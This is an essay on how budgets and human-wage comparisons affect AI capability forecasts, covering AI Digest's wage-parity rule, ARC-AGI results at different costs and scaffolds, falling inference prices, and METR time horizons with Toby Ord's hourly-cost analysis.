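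The organisers replied with a rough calculation, guessing that o3 had cost $20 per problem for the 8% score and $10,000 per problem for the 25% score. They guessed that a human would cost $200 per problem at the 8% level, for about four hours of a graduate student's time, and $1,000 at the 25% level, for about three days. By these estimates, the AI cost a tenth as much as a human at 8% and ten times as much at 25%. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of cost, the two costs are equal halfway between those scores, at about 16%.

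AI Digest then decided that an Epoch AI employee's remark about o3's costs had probably referred to the whole benchmark rather than to each problem. Its new guesses for o3 were $7 and $1,200 per problem, which made the AI about 29 times cheaper than a human at 8% and only 1.2 times more expensive at 25%. This moved the answer to about 24%. Halving the graduate student's wage would have lowered either the old or new answer by about three percentage points. The largest uncertainty was how much OpenAI had spent, so AI Digest listed the 24% as unconfirmed.

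Who ran the test mattered nearly as much. Epoch AI got at most about 18.7% from o3 in its own runs, and the 2025 question resolved to 40.7% on Epoch AI's figures. In Manifold's second market with the same title, traders argued over whether to count the 32% that OpenAI had announced for the smaller o3-mini with its own scaffold. One trader thought extra computation was a legitimate part of an AI system as long as the system never saw the answers. Another thought the score was meaningless when compared with results from a standard set-up. Neither said how much the run had cost, although the survey's rule depended on that cost.

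Lifland, who oversaw the survey's resolutions, took a similar view to the first trader. He said majority voting would be acceptable on FrontierMath if it cost no more than a human, because humans can try several approaches too. The rule therefore allows a model to make 100 tries and vote on an answer, but not to use the answer key to pick a correct try. The ban on using the answer key can matter more than the spending limit. Late in 2025, a trader pointed out that, by Epoch AI's count, 57% of FrontierMath had been solved in at least one run by any model, well above the 40.7% at which the question resolved.

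### Which human, and at what wage

The rule doesn't specify which human the AI's cost should be compared with. A graduate student at $50 an hour might need three eight-hour days for a problem that a specialist at $200 an hour solves in one hour. The AI could then spend up to $1,200 if compared with the student but only $200 if compared with the specialist, despite the specialist's higher wage. A careful employer would hire the specialist, if there is one and the employer knows whom to ask.

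On RE-Bench, the cost of human work can vary greatly with how people are hired. Binksmith and colleagues price a score of 1.27 at about $10,000, because it is the best of eight human attempts. But experts at the 90th percentile score 1.22 in a single eight-hour attempt, and hiring one of them would cost $3,000 even at twice the $1,500 price of a median attempt. The organisers acknowledge that paying stronger people for one attempt could be cheaper. An AI that scored just over 1.2 for $5,000 would pass or fail depending on which way of hiring the judge assumed.

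Human costs are harder to estimate when people fail. Under the rule, the judge adds whatever it would cost for humans to succeed. If a $200 attempt works one time in four and it is obvious when it has worked, the average cost of a success is $800. But on some questions, everyone who tries fails. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition in which the average team of mathematicians scored 19%, while at least one of the eight teams solved about 35% of the problems. No team solved the other 65% or so in the time allowed, so estimating their human cost means guessing what better-matched experts would do with more time. In its *FrontierMath* project on open problems, Epoch AI asks for a similar guess about how long the mathematician best suited to a problem would need for a 50% chance of solving it.

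The rule also leaves open whether to count the time a person needs to learn the code. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) reports that outside programmers hired by METR to fix problems in its own software took 5 to 18 times as long as people who already knew the code. At the same hourly wage, a repair that costs $100 from an insider would cost $500 to $1,800 from an outsider. The outsider is the fairer comparison if the AI starts with no knowledge of the code, but a company deciding whether to replace its current staff should use the insider's price. Lifland and Jurkovic expect the difference to shrink on longer tasks, which give a newcomer enough time to learn.

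Under this rule, education counts as a human cost only through higher wages, and training the model counts as an AI cost only through token prices. Counting training this way seems reasonable for a model with millions of users, but less so for a system that a company trains specially for one task, where training may cost far more than inference.

A forecaster must also decide whether the human may use AI. If AI tools cut a 24-hour job at $75 an hour to six hours, the human's wages for it drop from $1,800 to $450. Every improvement in the tools would then lower the budget for an AI working alone. A forecaster can avoid this by assuming that the human has only the tools available at the date of the forecast.

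### Applying the rule to an index

The Epoch Capabilities Index requires many more of these choices. Following the three steps for 37 benchmarks of, say, 200 questions each would require 7,400 estimates of human cost, plus the cost of each AI run, which developers often don't publish. Manifold's text specifies how to treat pass@k, which the judge has to consider separately for each benchmark, but not what to do if a system passes the cost test on 36 benchmarks and fails it on one. The judge could remove that one score and recalculate the index, disqualify the system or ignore the failure, and Lifland has the final say.

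One result over the cost limit, out of 37, would probably have little effect, especially since most of the market's answer options are five points wide. The limit should also be easy to meet on many benchmarks. WeirdML, for example, has 19 unusual machine-learning tasks that would each take a human a few hours. joelbkr writes in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that this amounts to hundreds of dollars of labour, while AI agents spend at most a few dollars per run.

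On short tasks, however, the rule can exclude an agent whose budget few people would call extravagant. OSWorld tests whether an AI can operate ordinary computer programs, and computer science students took about two minutes on a typical task. At $30 an hour, that is $1. An agent that takes 50 steps and reads 10,000 tokens at each one would use 500,000 tokens on reading alone. At $3 per million tokens, the price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that costs $1.50, which is more than the student's wage.

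The rule caps spending but doesn't require anyone to spend up to the cap, which is a bigger problem for forecasters. The question resolves to the highest score Epoch AI reports. Suppose a human costs $500 per task, and a system could score higher with $300 of inference than with $3. If the tester spends only $3, the higher score never appears. The survey then measures what AI did on the tester's budget rather than what it could do on the human's. joelbkr thinks this gap has grown. On PaperBench, a benchmark of replicating published machine-learning research, humans had four times as long as the AI agents. That was defensible in April 2025, when models stopped improving after a few hours, but he expects models from April 2026 to make much better use of a larger budget.

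### The cost and speed condition in AI 2027

Lifland also used wage parity in a forecast for AI 2027 that he wrote with Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch. They predict when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", which means the company can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. This is much more demanding than wage parity, but one of their methods uses parity as an intermediate step. It extrapolates METR's time horizon and adds the condition that the AI finish each task at least as quickly and cheaply as a human. AI Digest's survey has no speed condition, so an AI that took a month to do a one-day job could still pass.

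Lifland and Jurkovic say the added condition would not have changed METR's results at the time, because METR had spent less on AI than the humans cost. From a chart in METR's report, they estimate that AI was about 30 times cheaper than humans on the median task and perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper on average. The two figures can differ because a few runs are expensive. For example, if humans are paid $300 for each of five tasks and the AI runs cost $10, $10, $10, $20 and $150, AI is 30 times cheaper on the median task but only 7.5 times cheaper on average, because its average cost is $40.

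The claim isn't certain, because an average below the human cost doesn't mean every run was below it, but the margin is large. If half of all attempts failed and failures cost as much as successes, each success would cost twice as much as an attempt, and AI would still be 2.5 to 5 times cheaper on average.

The claim holds only if human cost is an upper limit. If METR had instead given the AI a budget equal to the human cost, the results might have been better. Lifland and Jurkovic expected only a small improvement, at least from more time. They guessed that an AI with a 40% success rate within human cost and speed would reach 45% to 50% if it could take ten times as long. Where success rises this slowly, Cotra would be right that the budget hardly matters.

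They do account for AI already being cheaper than humans. Lifland's median estimate for getting from human cost and speed to 30 times cheaper and faster is 6.9 months. They cut this by about half because AI started out 5 to 10 times cheaper. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 5 is 47% of the way to 30 and a factor of 10 is 68% of the way, so halving the estimate is about right.

Jurkovic expects the condition to matter more later on. His best guess is that the first systems with a superhuman coder's abilities will cost 10 to 100 times too much to compete with a human engineer. He also estimates that the price of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. Together, these guesses imply a gap of one to two years between the first system that can do the work and the first that can do it for no more than a human's wages. He allows that developers may keep inference costs low throughout, which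 would eliminate the gap.

### Arguments for and against wage parity

The main argument for wage parity is that it tracks economic use. A company with an adequate human employee has little reason to switch to an AI that costs more, whatever the AI can do in a demonstration. The limit also grows with the job. At $60 an hour, it is $10 for ten minutes of human work and $9,600 for 160 hours, whereas a fixed limit of $100 would be far too high for the short job and far too low for the long one. Wage parity also puts human and AI spending in the same unit. Cunningham's survey for METR points out that the two can't be compared without a common unit, such as dollars.

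Cunningham also suggests that for most current tasks, AI's success rate rises faster at first as the budget grows, but levels off sooner than the human's. If so, AI will often do better than humans when both have a small budget and worse when both have a large one, as in the organisers' guesses about o3. Wage parity identifies the budget at which humans overtake AI, which is useful to an employer deciding which work to automate.

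The argument against the rule is that some buyers would pay more for an AI than a human costs, because a result can be worth far more than the wages of the person who produces it. Suppose a result is worth $50,000, and the only specialist who could produce it for $2,000 is busy for a year. An AI that can produce it now for $10,000 is a bargain, even at five times the human cost. Scarcity of this kind is common in research. After OpenAI announced its solutions to ten open mathematics problems, the forecaster Nate Silver asked what the same resources would have achieved if spent on human mathematicians with strong incentives. As quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, he added that there aren't many working mathematicians. Hiring enough of them would raise their wages, so the human cost of one proof is a poor guide to the human cost of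 a thousand. If no human has ever done a task, there may be no human cost to compare with the AI's.

One remedy is to let AI cost a multiple of human wages. For its forecasts of artificial general intelligence, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) allows inference to cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour. This limit would admit the $10,000 specialist's job, but any multiple excludes some buyers who would pay more. A government might pay 100 times a hacker's wages for an AI that could break into a rival's network, particularly if it couldn't recruit the hacker. If prices fell tenfold a year, an AI at that price would meet AI Digest's rule two years after the government could first use it.

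## ARC-AGI scores at different budgets and the falling price of a result

As AI prices fall, a system that costs too much this year may be affordable next year, so people who disagree about the budget will often disagree about the date. The ARC-AGI benchmark illustrates this because ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, publishes costs alongside scores. Each of its original puzzles shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People usually find these puzzles easy, but GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024.

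### One system at two budgets

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview version of OpenAI's o3 on 100 private puzzles, at two settings that OpenAI chose. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples (separate tries) per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize now estimates the cost at $26 a puzzle for the smaller setting and $4,560 for the larger. It had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle to solve them.

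Each sample used about 56,000 tokens at both settings, so the extra money paid for more samples, not longer ones. The larger run cost $453,000 more and scored 11.8 points higher, which works out to about $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved.

ARC Prize's public leaderboard accepted only runs that cost less than $10,000, so the 75.7% qualified and the 87.5% didn't. A forecast for the end of 2024 that named a score but no budget could have come out either way:

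| Score forecast | No limit | $10,000 for all 100 puzzles | $5 a puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| At least 75% | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| At least 85% | Yes | Probably not | Almost certainly not |
| At least 90% | Not shown | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |

The answers for 85% depend on an estimate. With $10,000, o3 could have produced about 22 samples per puzzle. A straight line between the two results, with cost on a logarithmic scale, gives a score of about 79% for 22 samples and a cost of about $1,500 a puzzle for a score of 85%. For $5, o3 could have produced one sample, but ARC Prize did not test it with fewer than six samples.

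Some budgets were even smaller. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes contest entries that had to attempt 120 puzzles on $50 of compute, or about 42 cents per puzzle.

The cost of the o3 runs also depended on which price list ARC Prize used, because OpenAI hadn't yet set a price for o3. Willison, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original figure of $6,677 for a run on 400 public puzzles. That works out at $60 per million tokens, which was o1's price for output. ARC Prize switched to o1-pro's price, ten times as high, in March 2025, and to o3-pro's $80 per million in December 2025. The run that scored 75.7% cost about $2,000 at the first price, $20,000 at the second and $2,700 at the third. For more than eight months, it seemed to have cost twice the leaderboard's limit, even though it had qualified.

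Customers couldn't buy the preview at any of these prices. OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version, and The Decoder reported that the released version scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium one. A forecast that AI would reach the preview's scores would therefore have come true later if it counted only systems on sale.

### How a disputed budget becomes a disputed date

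*Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for 49 cents a puzzle. About three months later, in February 2026, its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 98% for 52 cents a puzzle, a result that ARC Prize verified. By 10 November 2026, AnotherWrapper's *ARC-AGI Leaderboard* (2026) showed GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash tied at 98.5%.

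Even when people agree about every test result, the date they give for AI first scoring 85% depends on the budget they allow. With no limit, the date is December 2024. With the $5 that a person would get, it is some time between then and February 2026, which may be more than a year later.

A simple formula gives the size of such gaps. Suppose a task costs b* today, the forecast allows B, and the price of this result falls by a factor of r each year. After t years the price is b*/rᵗ, which reaches B when:

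t = ln(b*/B) / ln(r)

A tenfold gap closes in 1.4 years if r is 5 and in one year if r is 10. A hundredfold gap takes twice as long. For two readers who allow different budgets, b* cancels out, and the dates on which they would declare success differ by:

ln(B_high/B_low) / ln(r)

A reader who allows $200 and one who allows $20,000 would thus date the same achievement 2.9 years apart at r = 5 and two years apart at r = 10, as long as its price falls through that whole range. An error in b* moves the date in the same way. Pricing o3's tokens at o1-pro's rate instead of o3-pro's raises b* by a factor of 7.5, which adds 1.3 years at r = 5 and 0.9 years at r = 10.

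If b* is infinite for every current system, the formula gives no date until a better system appears. After that, it can apply to the cheapest system available at each date.

With r between 5 and 10, the formula would have greatly overestimated how long the price of the ARC-AGI result took to fall. Going from $1,500 to $5 a puzzle is a 300-fold drop, which would take 3.5 years at r = 5 and 2.5 years at r = 10. It actually took at most 14 months, so r was above 130.

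The shape of o3's success curve helps explain this. Because 172 times as much compute added only 12 points, a new model that scored 12 points more at $26 would have cut the price of an 87.5% score from $4,560 to $26. A modest improvement in the model lowers b* far more where extra spending helps little than where it helps a lot. ARC-AGI was also a famous target. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and few everyday tasks get that much attention.

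### Estimates of how fast prices fall

Broader evidence points to slower declines. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of "very roughly" 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Epoch AI was responding to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had argued that progress through longer reasoning leaves users with a lasting cost on every task. Epoch AI agreed that the cost is real but argued that it is temporary.

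Epoch AI also cautions that the price of a given benchmark score may fall faster than the price of useful work, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and can be brittle elsewhere. It adds that there may be a size below which models can't act as capable agents, however well developers train them.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the trend from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available prices, then estimated how the cost of a given score changed over time. Their main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. The last column applies the delay formula to their results.

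| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Years to close a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 1.4 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 0.9 (0.7 to 1.4) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.5 (0.7 to never) |

The software benchmark is the closest of the three to paid work, and its estimate is the least certain. It rests on 13 data points, and its interval includes rising prices.

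The rate also varies within a benchmark. For models with the highest GPQA-Diamond scores, the price fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for those with the lowest. A tenfold gap would close in eight months at the faster rate and in more than four years at the slower one. Disputes over budgets mostly concern things that AI can only just do, so the faster rate may be more relevant, but there is little evidence that it holds outside benchmarks.

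Several causes contribute to these declines, and they needn't all continue. On GPQA-Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about 3.2 a year to better algorithms, broadly defined, 1.4 to cheaper hardware, and the remaining 1.2 or so to competition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains why some earlier estimates had token prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. One reason is that developers can make a model about 10 times cheaper to run by spending 10 to 100 times more on training. That is worth doing for a model that millions of people use, but a developer may not bother for a niche one.

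Prices could also rise for a while. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI warns that a shortage of computing capacity is likely if current trends continue, especially for agents that work with long records. It expects a shortage would raise the price of the most capable models, while everyday users moved to smaller ones. For a task that only the best models can do, r would then be below 1 and the formula would give no date.

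The price of a given score can fall while record scores become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. About half of the progress they measured on GPQA-Diamond coincided with higher spending. Forecasters who extrapolate the trend in record scores are therefore assuming that budgets will keep growing. If they expect a fixed budget, they should predict slower progress.

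### Prices per token and prices per task

Most published prices are per token, but b* is the cost of a finished task, which also depends on how many tokens the task takes. Token counts and token prices often move in opposite directions. In Epoch AI's example, a score of about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6, but the cost fell only about threefold because each token had become nearly three times as expensive. Someone who followed only token prices would have thought the result was getting more expensive. Models that reason at length can lead to the opposite error, because they can be cheap per token and still cost more per answer. The newsletter The Signal describes an AlphaSense study of 246 tasks in which expensive American models completed complex work for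 less money than cheap Chinese ones because they needed fewer tokens and steps.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two possible causes of rising spending per task. Users may be spending more on the same task or giving AI larger tasks. Only higher spending on the same task is relevant to whether b* for that task is falling.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 listed prices with benchmark scores to estimate how the price of a token changed for a model of constant ability. From January 2025 to July 2026 it fell by about 40% a year, which makes r about 1.7 and lengthens the time needed to close a tenfold gap to 4.5 years. The result depends heavily on the measure, since the prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year. Companies seldom cut the price of an existing model and tend to release a better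 one at a similar price.

Half of the decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered his data. From January to July 2026 the index didn't fall. The delay formula assumes a smooth decline, but a task is more likely to become affordable on the day a new model is released.

Zhu's estimate for finished tasks is inconclusive. Measured from April 2025, the price rose by about 36% a year. Measured from September 2025, it more than doubled, and from March 2026 it fell by 38% a year. All three uncertainty ranges include both a rise and a fall, and Zhu has withdrawn the claim about tasks he made in an earlier version. The main problem is that his source counted the tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so he had to apply those counts to all the earlier months.

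In a piece from September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the price per task falls much faster, by a factor of 13 a year. An Epoch AI report by Emberson and Roodman reached the same rate by tracking the cheapest way to get each level of performance, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. That method is closer to what a forecaster needs than Zhu's main index, which averages over everything on sale. Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models that were cheapest for some level of performance in the report, so they can't confirm or refute its estimate.

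### Whose prices, and on which date

A budget in dollars buys a different number of tokens depending on who is paying. Zhu used list prices, but large customers often negotiate discounts. Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, showing that the average price American businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in September. But the most advanced models' share of use also fell, from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. A move to cheaper models lowers the average even if no model's price changes, in which case a task that needs the best model costs as much as before.

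The exact date can matter too. The Signal reports that Google priced Gemini 3.7 Flash at $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens until 31 December, with both prices doubling on 1 January. The same budget could therefore buy twice as many tokens on 31 December as on the following day. DeepSeek began to charge twice as much at peak hours as at other times. *There's not enough AI* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July 2026. The price fell fivefold in one day, as much as it would in a year at r = 5. For a forecast with a deadline of 31 July, the judge would have to know whether to use the price on the day of the attempt or at the deadline.

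### One model, one day, two scaffolds

A forecast that states an exact budget can still be ambiguous if it doesn't specify the scaffold. ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the benchmark, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's launch-day results from September 2026 with two scaffolds. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

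| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The usual comparison is between the best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, which come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both scaffolds, the difference is still 36 points, and the run with the higher score cost a third less. More money doesn't explain any of this. In the Standard harness, the most expensive run had one of the lowest scores, probably because a model that reasons less before each move wastes more moves. (These amounts are what each run ended up costing, so they don't form a success curve.)

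A forecast that an AI will score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026 for at most $20,000 specifies a score, a date and a budget. Even so, it came true with the Provider Adapter and failed with the Standard harness.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare models from different companies, and thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. The argument for the adapter is that it is closer to how customers can use the model, and that human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, had already reported a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. The adapter seems the better choice for forecasting what AI can do, but a forecast of progress between models needs the same scaffold throughout. TNW's *OpenAI’s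 AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a scaffold where it could write and run code, and Astra built its own search programs for the games. The human testers had no such tools, so AI Digest's ban on unfair advantages might exclude those results regardless of what they cost.

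None of the runs in the table would have met ARC Prize's older spending limit. In September ARC Prize's leaderboard still had a note that it showed only systems costing less than $10,000 to run, although ARC Prize was reporting Astra's results. A forecaster who used that limit would have ruled out a score that the organisers accepted.

The runs also fail the human-cost test. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. That is about $18 for a completed game, so the $18,817 spent on Astra's 99.9% score would have paid people to complete more than 1,000 games, far more than the benchmark contains. ARC Prize suggests that a closer match to the cost of computation is the cost of electricity equivalent to the energy a player's brain uses, about 0.067 cents per game. But an employer has to pay the wage, which is about 19,000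 times higher even before bonuses. At r = 10, the price of a result would take 4.3 years longer to fall to the brain-energy budget than to the wage.

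## METR's time horizon and the dispute over its cost

METR's time horizon, which Cotra also forecast for 2026, measures an AI system by the length of task it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Multiplying that time by a wage gives a human cost, so the human-cost-equivalent budget is easy to work out for METR's tasks. METR instead lets each model spend about as much as it can make use of, which has led to an argument about whether the resulting horizons are affordable.

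### How METR computes a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

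METR paid people with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks, with bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4), while the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. METR researcher David Rein explains in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that using the geometric mean stops a few very slow people from dominating the result.

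An AI agent, meaning a model in a scaffold, then attempts every task several times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is how long the task takes humans, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, the curve predicts success on 64% of one-hour tasks, 36% of four-hour tasks and 12% of 20-hour tasks.

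A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and the agent's chance of success varies among tasks of that length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page for new measurements, reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed third. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on those tasks and successes can be recognised perfectly, one try solves 50% of all the tasks, two tries solve 58%, and unlimited tries solve only 67%.

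In January 2026 METR enlarged its set to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons. The new horizons were 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 121 for o3, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval for Opus of 170 to 729 minutes. The enlarged set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest, so the human cost of most of these tasks is also an estimate.

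METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, which changed the values somewhat. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

### Spending up to the plateau

Kwa and colleagues gave the models token limits high enough for their success rates to plateau. Every model did better with more tokens, but most levelled off far below the limit. METR still checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens. On its measurements page, METR mentions a token limit and a time limit for each run but doesn't give the figures. Anyone who forecasts a METR horizon is therefore forecasting the result under a budget that METR will choose later, to suit a model that may not exist yet.

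That budget was far below human pay in 2025. Kwa and colleagues priced human work at $143.61 an hour, the average annual pay of a mid-level Google engineer divided by 2,000 hours. More than 80% of the AI's successful runs cost less than 10% of what a human would have cost. For a two-hour task, that is less than $29, compared with $287 for the engineer. They concluded that spending on inference could increase substantially and still be competitive with human pay.

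That comparison covers only the cost of successful runs. A company would also pay for failed runs, and for someone to check which runs succeeded. In a small test on METR's own software, the people who maintained it took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade each attempt, which costs $8.38 at the same wage. This is 3% of the human cost of a two-hour task but 70% of the cost of a five-minute one, and half the jobs in the test took the maintainers five minutes. The study's chart of success against cost leaves out o3 and o4-mini, the two newest models in the study.

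METR (2026) acknowledged in July that its time-horizon method doesn't fully specify a budget. It considers this less important if agents level off well below human cost, but important if they are still improving when they have spent about as much as a human would be paid. If an agent stops improving after $20 on a task that costs $287 in wages, budgets of $29, $287 and $2,870 give the same result, and Cotra is right that the exact figure doesn't matter. If the agent is still improving at $287, its horizon differs at each of those budgets, and forecasters have to specify which one they mean.

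In his survey for METR, Cunningham suggests that spending the same amount on the AI as on the human is a natural choice, because it makes a time horizon easier to interpret. This would be the human-cost-equivalent budget.

### Ord's hourly costs

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, argued in December 2025 that METR's trend could mislead forecasters because it shows how long a task AI can do but not what the work costs. He proposed tracking an hourly cost:

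hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's 50% horizon / length of that horizon

An agent's hourly cost is the cost of running it on a task divided by the hours a human would need for that task, not the hours the AI takes. If task lengths and costs both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same. If lengths triple while costs rise fivefold, the hourly cost rises by two thirds a year. At that rate, an agent whose hourly cost starts at 10% of a human's wage would reach the full wage in about four and a half years.

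Ord asked METR for its cost data, but METR pointed out that he couldn't answer the question from its total spending, because it often spends many times more than necessary to make sure it reaches the plateau. Ord instead used a chart on METR's page about GPT-5, which shows how each model's horizon grows as its spending limit rises.

Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. For each model, Ord drew the line with the lowest hourly cost that touches the model's curve, and called the point of contact the sweet spot. The hourly cost falls until the sweet spot, because spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by more than 1%, and rises afterward, when the gain is less than 1%.

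Ord also marked a saturation point, where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. At that rate, doubling the budget lengthens the horizon by 7% and raises the hourly cost by 87%. He says the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly matches where the plateaus seem to begin.

On the chart, a human software engineer costs $120 an hour at best. The last column of the table shows the ratio of each of Ord's hourly costs to that wage.

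| Model | Point on its curve | Hourly cost | Budget for the task | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | Not stated | 0.003 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the plateau | $13 | Not stated | 0.11 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | $10 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 | $240 | 1.0 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | Not stated | 0.33 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 | 2.9 |

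GPT-5's budget has to rise about 25-fold to extend its horizon from 45 minutes to two hours. At that point it costs as much as the engineer, and Ord adds that the customer is paying for an agent that fails half the time. Humans often fail too. Only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded on METR's tasks of a minute or more, and the human cost excludes the failures because they don't count towards a task's length. Kwa and colleagues think many people gave up because the pay scheme made it worthwhile to move on, so counting every failure would overstate the human cost.

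Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both their sweet spots and their saturation points. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He concludes that METR's trend depends partly on unsustainable growth in spending, and that affordable use of AI will fall further and further behind the trend.

How far the affordable horizon lags behind the headline horizon depends on how quickly prices fall. At $350 an hour, o3 costs 2.9 times as much as the human. If prices fell between fivefold and tenfold a year, that gap would close in six to eight months. If the headline horizon doubled every four months, the affordable horizon would be between a quarter and two fifths of it at any given time. Forecasts would then need a substantial but constant correction. The delay would keep growing, as Ord predicts, only if each new generation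 of models started further above the human wage than the last.

### How firm the numbers are

The prices for OpenAI's models are the weakest part of the evidence. They appear from METR's page to be estimates based on the price of the older o1, and Ord wouldn't be surprised if they were several times too high. If o3 cost a third of the estimate, its $350 would drop to $117, just below the human wage. Overestimates could also create a false trend, because OpenAI's models had both long horizons and high estimated prices. Ord found a similar METR chart that uses tokens instead of dollars. It still shows longer horizons going with higher token use, but with a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest.

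Some curves stay flat for a long time, then jump at the end. Ord explains that certain models don't submit an answer until the last moment, so they must have been making progress that the chart didn't show. METR originally published the chart to show that it might have stopped GPT-5 before its performance levelled off. If it did, the plateau rule failed for GPT-5, and both its horizon and its saturation point are uncertain.

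METR has since enlarged its set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and o3's from 94 to 121. If spending stayed the same, the longer horizons alone would cut GPT-5's $120 an hour to about $77 and o3's $350 to about $272. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) put the usual error in a horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, which would turn $120 an hour into anything from $60 to $240. Comparisons between models are a little more reliable, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy raises every model's horizon.

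Ord lists most of these problems himself, and adds that he had only a few models, didn't plot hourly cost against release date and didn't calculate a trend line. His figures show that an agent at the top of its range can cost as much as a person, but they are much weaker evidence that this is becoming more common.

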